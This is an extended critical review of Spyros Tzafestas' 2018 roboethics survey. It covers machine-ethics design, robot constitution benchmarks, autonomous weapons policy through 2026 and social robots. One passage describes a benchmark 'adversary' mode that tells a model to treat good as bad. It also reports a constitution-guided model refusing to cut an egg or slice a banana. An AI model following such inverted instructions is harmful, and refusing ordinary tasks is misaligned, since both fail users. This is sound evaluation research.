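# Spyros Tzafestas' "Roboethics: Fundamental Concepts and Future Prospects" (2018)

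## The article, its author and what it means by roboethics

Roboethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies the design, use and social effects of robots. Spyros Tzafestas' *Roboethics* (2018) is a review article that introduces the field to newcomers and reports no original experiments. In 25 pages, Tzafestas covers definitions, ethical theories, ways of building morality into a robot and six areas of application, then looks ahead to robots with human-level intelligence.

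The article introduces *ROBOETHICS*, a special issue of the open-access journal *Information* that Tzafestas edited. The journal received the manuscript on 31 May 2018, accepted a revised version on 13 June and published it on 20 June. Three weeks is fast for peer review, though less surprising for a guest editor's survey of material he had mostly published before. The issue contains eight papers, two of them by Tzafestas (this review and a three-page editorial). The other six are on narrower questions, such as whether the law should treat robots as persons.

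Tzafestas, born in Corfu in 1939, is a control engineer. According to the biography on the National Technical University of Athens' page *Spyros Tzafestas*, he directed the university's robotics laboratory until he retired in 2006 and stayed on as professor emeritus. The biography lists ethics last among his research interests, after control theory and robot path planning. His book on the subject appeared nine years after he retired.

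### The book behind the article

That book is Tzafestas' *Roboethics* (2016), which Springer in fact released in the summer of 2015. It has twelve chapters and about 200 pages. In the article's conclusion, Tzafestas writes that the article's core follows the book's structure. In the book, medical robots, assistive robots for people with disabilities, social robots and war robots each had a chapter. Self-driving cars, cyborgs (people or animals with mechanical or electronic parts in their bodies) and privacy each had only a section in a chapter of "additional" issues. The article makes self-driving cars and cyborgs full branches of roboethics and drops the privacy section, so privacy appears only as an item in the lists for other areas.

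He also drops two chapters, one on Japanese roboethics, intercultural questions and robot legislation, and one on "mental robots", his term for robots with cognition, intelligence, autonomy, consciousness and conscience. He replaces them with a new section on future prospects, which includes a forecast of human-level robots by 2040.

A smaller but important cut is to the book's chapter on social robots, which had about fourteen pages of case studies, including children playing with Sony's robot dog AIBO and elderly people with the robot seal Paro. The article mostly just lists these robots by name, so the reader learns which ethical issues they might raise but hardly anything about what happened when people used them.

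George Bekey, reviewing Tzafestas' book *Roboethics* for *Computing Reviews* in November 2015, called it "a remarkably complete and concise approach to the field of robot ethics". He thought it could serve as the textbook for a course of its own, "with additional references", or as a supplement in a robotics course. His praise should be discounted somewhat, because the publisher chose the excerpt for its page on the book, and Bekey had co-edited an earlier collection, *Robot Ethics*, which Tzafestas recommends in his first chapter. Still, "complete and concise" seems a fair description of what Tzafestas was trying to do, and the article has the same strengths on a smaller scale.

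### Veruggio's definition and the two lists of levels

The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, according to his *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006). He thought it caught on quickly partly because it recalls "bioethics". He officially proposed it in early 2004 at the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo, a two-day meeting of roboticists, philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists. In *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005), Veruggio explained why the subject was urgent by pointing to nuclear physics and genetic engineering. Researchers in both fields had faced the ethical side of their work only after troubling events, when a shocked public was already calling for bans or strict controls.

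Tzafestas adopts Veruggio's definition. It describes roboethics as an applied ethics that develops scientific, cultural and technical tools which people of different social groups and beliefs can share. The tools have two purposes: to encourage robotics that advances society and individuals, and to help prevent its misuse against humankind. (Tzafestas credits the definition to the 2005 paper, which does not contain it. Veruggio gives it as his own in an interview, Veruggio and Operto (2010), in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*.)

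This definition's author wants tools that work across cultures, which makes the loss of the book's intercultural chapter more awkward. The definition also has approval of robotics built in. If the only danger is misuse, the robot itself is presumably fine, which leaves little room to conclude that nobody should build a certain kind of robot at all. Tzafestas evidently wants to allow for that conclusion, because his later list of open questions includes which types of robots, if any, engineers should not design.

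He then divides roboethics into "three levels", and a page or so later divides it into three levels again, with different contents and no word on how the two lists relate. The second list comes from Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos, in *Roboethics*, a guest editorial of 2011 that Tzafestas misdates to 2001, a year before the word existed. The editorial clears up the confusion. In it Veruggio and his co-editors separate three things that people mean by ethics in robotics, and they attach the names from the first list to the contents of the second. So there is only one scheme:

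| Level | Tzafestas' first list | Tzafestas' second list | Who answers for the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roboethics | Philosophy, humanities, social sciences | The ethical theory that people adopt | Humans |
| Robot ethics, or machine ethics | Science and technology | The code of ethics inside the robot | Humans |
| Robot's ethics | Mostly science fiction | The morality of a robot with a conscience | The robot |

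The article omits the last column, which gives the scheme its purpose. Veruggio and colleagues regard a robot that follows a built-in code as still a tool. It is unaware of the choices its makers put into it, so the makers bear the responsibility. Only a robot that understood the consequences of its actions and chose those actions freely would be a moral agent, able to act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for what it does. They call that case speculative and set it aside. Tzafestas marks it as mostly science fiction in his first list, but his second list puts the robot's conscience next to the other two levels without that warning, so someone who read only the second list would think it was a current concern.

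Tzafestas continues to use "roboethics" loosely, for the whole field. In the 2010 interview Veruggio, who founded the field, insisted that roboethics is the human ethics of those who design, make and use robots, not an "ethical chip" in the hardware. Yet under the heading "roboethics methodologies" Tzafestas describes top-down and bottom-up approaches, which program moral rules into a robot or let it learn them. In Veruggio's scheme this is machine ethics, the attempt to build ethical rules or ethical judgement into the machine itself. Tzafestas' broader usage is fine as long as the reader remembers that Veruggio's was narrower.

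### Asaro's questions and the attitudes at Sanremo

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, divided the subject differently, into three questions that Tzafestas adopts as fundamental. The first is how people can act ethically through or with robots. The second is how engineers can design robots that act ethically, and whether a robot could ever be a true moral agent. The third is how we should understand the ethical relations between humans and robots. This includes whether it is right to make robot soldiers or nurses, how people and robots should treat each other, and whether robots should have rights.

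Asaro begins with a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people. Should it obey its owner, the more powerful of the two, or whoever makes the more ethical request? A human would have to choose a way of deciding, but a robot's designers make that choice for it, and even if it learns its rules, they chose how it learns. The question is therefore largely about the designers. For this reason Asaro treats his three questions as parts of one problem, how to distribute moral responsibility in systems of people and machines. He concludes that a workable robot ethics has to consider "the whole assembly" of both. Tzafestas makes the same demand in nearly the same words, but derives it from systems theory and cites two of his own books for it.

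The article also lists what people take robots to be: mere machines, artefacts that raise ethical concerns by their nature, moral agents, or moral patients, meaning beings whose treatment by others can be right or wrong for their own sake. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) had a bolder fourth entry, robots as a new species morally better than their makers. Tzafestas replaced it with the moral patient, which is a more useful category because one can ask whether a robot deserves consideration without assuming that it is better than anyone.

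He also reports three attitudes of scientists and engineers towards roboethics itself. Some have no interest in it, because they consider their work purely technical. Some care about short-term questions and think in terms of good and bad behaviour. The rest care about long-term, global effects. Veruggio and Operto, whom Tzafestas cites here, credit this classification to the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who drew it from the debates at Sanremo. It is therefore one observer's impression of one meeting, and none of the accounts includes a count of how many people held each view. The meeting was a symposium on roboethics, so most roboticists who do not care about ethics presumably did not attend.

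Tzafestas' summary also leaves out what worried Cerqui's long-term group, reducing it to "global, long-term impact". According to Veruggio's 2005 record, the group was concerned about the digital divide between rich and poor countries, or between the young and the elderly, and wondered whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to the others. Because Tzafestas' article ends with superintelligence, many readers will assume that "long-term" refers to that, when at Sanremo it meant something closer to global justice.

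### Three ethical theories

Roboethics has to apply some ethical theory, and Tzafestas briefly describes three. To see how they differ, suppose a nursing home gives a robot pet to a woman with dementia, who believes that the animal is alive and is happier for it.

Virtue theory goes back to Aristotle. Its central question is what character a person needs to live well, so virtue theorists judge people more than single actions. In the nursing home, they would want to know whether the staff are acting out of kindness or just want the woman to be quiet.

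Deontological theory, which Tzafestas associates with Kant, is the view that an action is right or wrong depending on whether it follows duties and rules, not on its results. The rules must apply to everyone and require respect for every person. If there is a duty not to deceive, the woman's happiness does not excuse the deception.

In John Stuart Mill's version of utilitarian theory, the right action is the one with the best expected results for everyone affected. For each available action, one multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds these up across everyone affected, and then picks the action with the highest total. The woman's comfort counts in favour of the robot, while her distress if she finds out, or if the robot goes away for repair, counts against it.

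Tzafestas explains the utilitarian "greatest good" as well-being in the sense of pleasure or happiness, which he mistakenly calls its Aristotelian meaning. Mill identified the good with pleasure, whereas Aristotle thought the highest good was a life of virtuous activity and explicitly rejected the life of pleasure.

He names a few other theories, such as justice as fairness, and advises combining rules from several, since no single theory can cover every situation in a changing world. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because the theories conflict in exactly the cases where one needs guidance, as with the robot pet, and he does not say which to follow. When he turns to programming robots, he drops virtue theory anyway and works only with duties and consequences.

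### Harm first

Tzafestas writes that the primary concern of roboethics is to make sure that a robot does no harm, and "only secondarily" to settle the moral status of robots, resolve human dilemmas or study ethical theories. More autonomous robots will need more advanced safety controls. He adds that the dangers do not differ in kind from those of factories, chemical processes or weapons.

This ranking comes from Asaro, who wrote twelve years earlier that a robot ethic should primarily prevent harm and "only secondarily" resolve the moral status of robots, human moral dilemmas or moral theories. The remark about safety controls also follows Asaro closely. Tzafestas does not name him here, so a reader could easily take the ranking for the author's own view as an engineer.

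The article leaves out Asaro's argument that robot ethics can start from liability law without waiting for philosophers to agree on what moral agency is. Asaro observed that there is no generally accepted moral theory, but courts still settle questions of responsibility, and manufacturers are already liable for the harm that mass-produced robots do. Engineers will probably first feel compelled to build ethical robots because the law requires it. Asaro also feared that people would call robots moral agents too early and so escape responsibility for what they do through them. He thought robot ethics has to prevent that evasion as well as the harm.

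This argument makes the ranking persuasive for a robot vacuum cleaner or a surgical arm. The moral status of robots can probably wait, but it is doubtful that ethical theory can. Asaro himself counted hurt feelings among the harms and admitted that preventing harm is "not straightforward". Whether the robot pet harms the woman in the nursing home depends on whether a comforting deception is a harm, and the deontologist and the utilitarian may well disagree about that. War robots are even harder because their makers intend them to do harm. Someone has to decide which harm is permissible before any engineer can design a safety system to prevent the rest.

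## Whether a robot can act morally, and how it might be built to

The first two of the four views of robots that Tzafestas lists are easy to combine, and many engineers probably hold both. One can regard a robot as a mere machine and still think it raises ethical concerns that a lathe does not, such as the loss of privacy when a robot follows an elderly man around his flat and sees him undress. Calling robots moral agents or moral patients is more contentious.

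In the entry on moral agents, Tzafestas writes that they need not have free will, mental states, emotions or responsibility. This is odd, because a moral agent in the usual sense is responsible for what it does. Without responsibility, such an agent is only a machine whose behaviour people can judge as good or bad. Hardly anyone denies that such machines are possible, so the real dispute is about responsibility.

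### Bryson, Veruggio and the "ethical chip"

Tzafestas quotes a good short statement of the "mere machine" view but wrongly credits it to Roger K. Moore. According to the statement, robots belong to us, people, companies and governments build, own and program them, and whoever owns and operates a robot is responsible for what it does. The words are by Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, and the web address in Tzafestas' reference is hers. He repeats the mistake in his section on the future. His version also ends with "what he does" where Bryson has "it", which blurs the distinction between robots and people that the passage is meant to draw.

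In *Robots should be slaves*, Bryson argues that nobody should describe robots as persons or give them moral or legal responsibility. Despite the harsh title, her argument is about ownership and does not recommend cruelty. She holds that people determine a robot's goals and behaviour, and like Asaro, she makes no exception for robots that learn. She thinks humanising robots dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about who gets resources and who takes the blame.

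Bryson's post for the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, defines a moral agent as something that society holds responsible for the changes it causes. If that is right, society has to decide whether a robot is a moral agent, and no discovery about the robot's inner workings could settle the question. Bryson thinks society should decide that robots are not moral agents. One of her reasons is that punishing a robot would achieve nothing because engineers build good AI systems in modules and could always remove whatever part registered the punishment as pain.

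At a meeting of British research councils in 2010, Boden, Bryson and colleagues turned this position into rules for designers, builders and users, published in *Principles of robotics* (2017). One rule is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Another is that anyone should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a given robot, perhaps from a register like the one for cars.

In the interview where Veruggio says roboethics is not an "ethical chip", he and Operto contrast his school with one that develops safety procedures for engineers to implement on robots, which Veruggio calls "Robot-Ethics". He also complains that much of the confusion about robot consciousness and emotions comes from using the same words for different things. He compares this to reasoning that because dogs have four legs and this thing has four legs, it is a dog. He proposes marking the robot's version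 with a star, so that humans have intelligence and robots have intelligence*. By the same notation, a robot that reliably follows a moral code would have morality*.

These arguments are persuasive about who should take the blame, but they don't settle what a robot should do when something unforeseen happens while its owner is asleep. Boden and her colleagues accept that robots may learn, and that users may make them do things their designers did not expect. Someone still has to choose how the robot will make decisions. One can agree with Bryson about responsibility and still want a robot to have good rules, just as one wants a car to have good brakes.

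### Programming the rules

Tzafestas thinks that an ethical robot must at least be able to predict the results of acting or not acting, judge each option against a set of ethical rules, and select the most ethical one.

The top-down approach supplies the rules in advance. Tzafestas distinguishes two meanings of "top-down" and wants robots to combine both. In control engineering, it means breaking a task into simpler subtasks arranged in a hierarchy. In ethics, it means choosing a theory first and working out what it implies for particular situations.

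Tzafestas' first example is Isaac Asimov's three laws, from the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Asimov later added a higher law against harming humanity as a whole. Tzafestas classes the laws as deontological, which is only partly right. The ban on injuring people is a duty in the ordinary sense, but the ban on allowing harm requires the robot to predict outcomes and prevent bad ones, much as a utilitarian robot would.

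Asimov wrote stories about the laws going wrong. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury has orders to fetch fuel from a pool that is dangerous to it. The order and the danger balance, so the robot runs in circles around the pool until a man walks into danger and the first law overrides both. Boden and her colleagues add the practical objections that a robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm, and that even people get confused about what instructions mean. They also think Asimov was wrong to address his laws to robots, since any law has to bind the humans who design and use them.

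Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, set a stricter standard in 2008. Tzafestas reports his three conditions:

- The robot takes only permissible actions.
- It performs every relevant action that is obligatory for it, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions".
- The robot, or in some cases a system that oversees it, can prove that an action is permissible, obligatory or forbidden, and someone can explain the proof in ordinary English.

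The demand for proof distinguishes this approach from Asimov's laws. An inspector could check the reasoning before the robot moved, and an investigator could find the faulty premise after an accident. But a proof only shows that an action follows from the ethical code, so a robot with a bad code will prove bad actions permissible. The clause about ties and conflicts also leaves aside most of the cases that people find hard. Tzafestas handles conflicts by treating the rules as *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them, but someone still has to decide how much weight each duty gets.

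A utilitarian robot has no such list of duties. Tzafestas says it must be able to describe every situation in the world, produce alternative actions, predict the situation each would lead to, and evaluate how good that situation is. He recognises that the robot's choices depend on how the designer defines "goodness" and what the robot is told to optimise. Nobody can describe every situation in the world, so a real robot would also have to work with a small and possibly wrong selection of facts.

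### A patient refuses a dose

These designs can lead a care robot to act very differently. If a patient refuses the medicine it brings her, the robot could respect her refusal or override it, for example by hiding the medicine in her food.

Under Asimov's first law, the robot seems bound to override her, because she may come to harm if it does nothing. Her order to leave her alone does not change this, because preventing harm takes priority over obedience. Medicating her against her will is arguably also an injury, but then the first law forbids both options and the robot is stuck, like the one circling the pool.

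A utilitarian robot does a calculation. Suppose that missing the dose leads to a harm of 20 units with probability 0.1, that overriding the patient costs 3 units in distress and lost trust, and that the medicine, if she takes it, removes the risk entirely. Then:

- respecting the refusal has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2;
- overriding it costs 3.

The robot leaves her alone. If the probability is 0.2, the expected harm of respecting her refusal is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is more than 3, so the robot overrides her. The decision changes at a probability of 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15. It is doubtful that any robot or doctor could reliably tell a risk of 0.1 from one of 0.2 for a single missed dose. The 3 is a bigger problem because it is someone's judgment of how much a patient's refusal matters, not a measurement. A designer who chose 5 instead would have built a robot that respects her refusal at either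 probability.

Bringsjord's robot would consult its code, and if the code contains a rule that a competent adult may refuse treatment, the robot can prove that overriding her is forbidden, whatever the odds. This fits the principles of medical ethics that Tzafestas lists later in the article, the first of which is the patient's right to accept or refuse treatment. But the robot would still have to judge whether this woman is competent that evening. Boden and her colleagues also mention refusing treatment, as part of a person's right to control her own life, and suggest that designers protect such rights with features like an off-switch.

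### Learning, and the hybrid Tzafestas prefers

In the bottom-up approach, the robot learns from experience. It perceives its surroundings, plans from its sensor data, acts and adapts. Its designers use prior knowledge only to specify the task, not to fix how the robot controls itself. Tzafestas compares this to how children develop a conscience. By learning from how experienced nurses handled thousands of refusals, a care robot might pick up distinctions that nobody had managed to write down, such as the difference between a patient who refuses after thinking about it and one who refuses out of fear. It would also pick up the nurses' bad habits, including any tendency to overrule patients who complained a lot.

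Tzafestas concludes that an ethical learning robot needs a hybrid of both approaches. He does not explain how to divide the work between them or which should take priority when they conflict, and a designer needs to know both. For the refused dose, one sensible division would be a fixed rule against ever medicating by force or deceit, while the robot learns when to ask again and when to call a nurse.

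Tzafestas was more cautious in his earlier book, where he warned that ethics may be impossible to specify precisely enough to program. In the article, he reports a similar doubt only about the laws of war. If ethics can't be specified that precisely, this is a serious problem for a purely top-down robot and a smaller one for a hybrid, which doesn't need every distinction written down. But the hybrid's fixed rules must still be precise enough for the machine to apply.

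### Three levels of robot morality

Tzafestas then sorts robots into three levels of morality. The designer and user are entirely responsible for the actions of a robot with operational morality. A robot with functional morality can make moral judgements "without top-down instructions from humans", and its designers can no longer predict what it will do. A robot with full morality is so intelligent that it chooses its actions autonomously and is therefore fully responsible for them.

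The levels come from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* (2009) Tzafestas cites, but his wording changes the middle one, functional morality. For Wallach and Allen, this is a broad range between simple tools and full moral agents. A machine falls within it if it can itself assess and respond to some of the morally important features of a situation, even if it does so by applying rules that people gave it. On Tzafestas' wording, a robot that applied Bringsjord's code would have no functional morality, because its instructions came from the top down, and neither would the hybrid he recommends.

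The step to full morality also needs more argument. Wallach and Allen put autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations on separate scales, which Tzafestas reproduces in a diagram, and a machine could be high on the first and low on the second. An owner also does not necessarily stop being responsible when a robot chooses for itself, and Bryson would say that the owner decided to let it.

### Tests of written rules

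When asked about Asimov's laws in 2009, a roboticist objected that "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed this obstacle, because an engineer can now put the rules into the model's instructions as ordinary text. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much such rules help. They call a set of these rules a constitution.

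Each item in their test, the ASIMOV benchmark, describes or shows a situation and gives a proposed action. The researchers built the situations from American hospital injury reports, photographs of homes and offices to which an image generator had added a hazard such as a chainsaw, and invented dilemmas. The evaluation set has 2,273 proposed actions and 1,140 human labels. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to say whether the action was undesirable or, when given a constitution, whether the action violated it. The score is how often the model agreed with the human raters. In a second, "adversary" mode, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution if it had one.

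| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten automatic amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Generated constitution with the best average | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline figure of 84.3% is the last row's average over the two modes, so it isn't comparable with the 83.6% for a model without a constitution. Even within normal mode the comparison is rough, because that model was given a different, vaguer question.

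In normal mode, written rules added little. "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, slightly more than Asimov's laws, and Sermanet and colleagues suspect that such results reflect the model's own judgement more than the rule. The rules made a large difference when that judgement was corrupt. Long, specific constitutions worked best in that case, presumably because a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" means the same whether or not the model's judgement is corrupt. But the constitution in the last row runs to about 298,000 characters, too long for most people to check.

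The researchers call their method bottom-up, but they use the term differently from Tzafestas. A language model wrote rules to prevent the accidents in the generated scenes, and software then merged the rules, looked for counterexamples and amended the rules to address them. One counterexample to Asimov's first law was a surgeon robot that refuses to operate because cutting is an injury, so the amended law required the robot to minimise harm instead. Repeated amendment made Asimov's laws score worse, as the table shows, although this change sounds like an improvement. The whole system is a hybrid, because the finished constitution works top-down, as a text that the robot consults, while a learned model interprets it.

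It also made mistakes, as one would expect of a hybrid whose rules leave more room for interpretation than they seem to. In a live demonstration over video, the model rejected using a knife on a person's hand, citing its rule against harming living things. It applied the same rule to cutting an egg, and it rejected slicing a banana because the banana was fragile. These explanations are in ordinary English, as Bringsjord wanted, but they are not proofs, and no one could have predicted the decision about the egg from reading the rule. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a robot needs common sense to interpret one.

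*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a companion study by three of the same researchers, had a more impressive result. On questions drawn from science fiction, the model's agreement with human preferences rose from 79.4% without a constitution to 95.8% with the best one. The robots and AIs in the original stories made the preferred choice only 21.2% of the time. But the constitutions also came from science fiction, and there were few human raters, so the rise probably overstates how much written rules would help in a real setting such as a kitchen.

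A later version of the benchmark tests separately whether models can identify dangers and whether they follow safety limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models 319 written scenarios based on injury reports. The three leading models of the time correctly named the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of cases. The researchers then showed models 164 images, each with a written limit on what the robot could handle, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to suitable objects. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the limit.

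Jindal and colleagues reduced violations by training one of Google's robotics models on 200 further examples. They taught it to list every object in the picture and mark whether each one satisfied the limit before pointing, and they penalised it for each violation. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models they compared. This is the best evidence here for Tzafestas' hybrid, because people wrote the rule and the model learned how to apply it. However, the rule was an easy kind, since everyone agrees on what counts as breaking a weight limit, while nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for the patient who refuses her medicine. The training examples were also generated in the same way as the test.

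Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements are not enough to show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 that follow a situation as it develops. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), from Google DeepMind, similarly introduces a test of whether the robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Most people would want the care robot to ask for help, but neither Asimov's laws nor the two-way utilitarian calculation includes that option.

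The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the reasoning model released with that test, reports significant gains in following safety instructions. It also tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, with healthcare as the first example.

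## Where robots are used and what is disputed there

People disagree most sharply about three of the six areas Tzafestas surveys: war robots, social robots and self-driving cars. Medical robots, robotic aids for disabled people and cyborgs mostly raise questions that medicine already faced before it had robots.

### War robots

According to Tzafestas, supporters of military robots say the robots save soldiers' lives, for instance by clearing roadside bombs. They also say autonomous weapons could fight more ethically than soldiers, who may overreact and break the laws of war out of anger, fatigue or revenge. Opponents reply that autonomy itself is the problem, that no controls on such weapons would ever be good enough, and that states must ban them entirely.

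Using robots to clear bombs is hardly controversial, since they can do it without deciding to kill anyone. The ethical argument for using robots in combat depends on whether they would obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. A robot feels no anger, but it also feels no pity, and it will refuse an unlawful order only if someone has built it to do so.

These laws come from just war theory, which covers when a state may go to war, how it must fight and how it should make peace. Three of the theory's requirements are especially hard for robots to meet.

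**Discrimination** means attacking only people who are doing harm. In 2018, Tzafestas thought that robots were far from recognising lawful targets reliably, even at close range. He added that the law has no clear definition of a civilian, so the problem is only partly technical. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and a better camera may not be enough to tell which he is doing.

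**Proportionality** means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To apply this rule, a weapon would need to assign values to a bridge and to the family living next to it, much as the care robot had to put a number on a patient's distress. Commanders disagree about such values, and programmers don't know any better what they should be.

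**Responsibility** is the problem of deciding whom to punish when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. Tzafestas lists the designer, the manufacturer, the supervisor, the commander, the head of government and the robot itself. Even without the robot, which Bryson rules out, a court still has to choose among the humans, and it may find that none of them intended or could have foreseen the killing.

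Tzafestas also lists three objections to autonomous weapons, without weighing them. One is that the laws of war are too difficult to program. This objection may weaken as technology improves, although the problem with proportionality would remain. Another is that taking humans out of the firing decision is wrong in itself. Data on accuracy will not persuade people who believe this, while those who disagree will ask why it is better for a civilian to be shot by a frightened young soldier than by a machine.

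The objection that robots make war easier to start seems the most serious, because it follows from the supporters' best argument, that robots spare soldiers. A side that expects to lose fewer soldiers has less reason to avoid war, even if its robots never hit a civilian. But remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles also reduce the risk to soldiers, so this objection alone cannot justify a ban on autonomy in particular.

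### The survey that Tzafestas cites

In his conclusion, Tzafestas asks whether robots should make life-or-death decisions and points to a worldwide survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, but gives no results. He appears to cite Robohub's *Should robots make life/death decisions* (2015), an April post inviting people to take the survey. The Open Roboethics initiative published the results seven months later in *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015).

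Public opinion has some legal weight here because the Martens Clause, in the protocols to the Geneva Conventions, places people under the protection of "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that existing law does not cover. Legal scholars disagree about how to apply the clause.

The survey was online, in 14 languages, and drew 1,002 respondents from 54 countries. It compared autonomous weapons, which decide to use lethal force without human input, with remotely operated ones, where a distant person decides. At least 915 people answered all six main questions, two of which asked for the best reason for and against autonomous weapons. The other four had these results:

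| Question | Most common answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Would you support your country using autonomous rather than remotely operated weapons in a war? | No | 71% |
| Would you rather be attacked by autonomous than by remotely operated weapons? | No | 60% |
| If there is to be a ban on certain types, which types should it cover? | All of them | 67% |
| Should anyone develop or use autonomous weapons? | No | 56% |

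The 67% probably overstates support for a total ban, because respondents were asked what a ban should cover, not whether there should be one. When asked directly, 56% were in favor. Some respondents may also have changed their minds, since the direct question came last, after they had considered reasons on both sides. *How to Engage the Public* (2015), which discusses this and other surveys, warns that question framing can bias such results.

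The sample is a bigger weakness, because anyone could take part, the organisers asked people to share the link with friends, and 37% of respondents came from the United States or Canada. In the Open Roboethics initiative's *2015 Report* (2015), a short web summary, the organisers admit that they did not get representative numbers from all 54 countries.

A later poll supports this. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019), 61% of adults opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Opposition was up from 56% two years earlier. Opinion varied widely between countries, with 50% in favour in India and 78% against in Turkey. Human Rights Watch commissioned the poll for a campaign against these weapons, so it is not a neutral source either.

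### Who decides to fire in 2026

Tzafestas wrote in 2018 that the decision to fire "still lies with the human operator", though the gap between human and autonomous firing was shrinking. Apparently, a human operator no longer makes that decision for every weapon.

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. According to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), Ukrainian investigators who examined this and other wrecks believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from such a system. Both accounts rely on a *New York Times* report, and the evidence comes from one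 side in the war.

The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, seems to overstate the facts, because The Insider reports that operators had first directed the drone. If the investigators are right, people decided where to send it and the software then selected the target. Whether a human "decided to fire" depends on which of these choices is meant, and a treaty would have to specify this. Such a treaty would also be hard to enforce. Ruberry notes that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

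Toggweiler (2026), in *Ukraine*, reports that Ukraine, like Russia, has tried this, and that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test two years earlier. Still, activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed forces have used, in only select cases, drones that strike independently.

Diplomats have moved more slowly. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026)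 reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. States now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument, which may or may not be binding. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but Farge also describes the agreement as watered down.

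Some observers now want a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention. They could draw on wide support in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto and 163 states backed a resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 1997 treaty against landmines came about in a similar way. But the United States and Russia never joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out two of the countries it most needs to bind.

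### Social robots

Sociorobots, Tzafestas' word for robots built to interact socially with people, seldom apply physical force, so the dangers he lists are mostly emotional. The robot pet in the nursing home risks deceiving residents and making them so attached to it that even a repair distresses them. A robot that works as a therapist poses another danger because it has some power over the patient, and might not let her stop an exercise when she is tired or in pain.

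Tzafestas wants the robot to let the patient stop, as a human therapist would. This is clearly right when the patient is in pain, but good therapists also persuade people to do one more repetition than they feel like doing. A robot that stopped at the first complaint would be safe but not very useful. It needs to distinguish pain from reluctance, and when it can't, it should err on the side of stopping.

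According to Wullenkord and Eyssel's review *Societal and Ethical Issues in HRI* (2020), some scholars consider it legitimate for a robot to deceive its user if this makes the user feel comfortable, while others reject deception under any circumstances. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh holds that a robot can never be a friend in Aristotle's sense, because such friendship has to be mutual, but he doubts that a robot companion necessarily deceives anyone. Wullenkord and Eyssel suggest asking in each case whether the robot's behaviour is deceptive and, if so, whether the user benefits.

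Concerns about robots have grown faster than the evidence for them. Pareto Boada, Román Maestre and Torras Genís (2021), in *The ethical issues of social assistive robotics*, found 26 ethical issues in 56 publications and grouped them under well-being, care and justice. They counted an issue even if a publication only mentioned it, so their figures show what scholars worry about, not how often robots cause harm.

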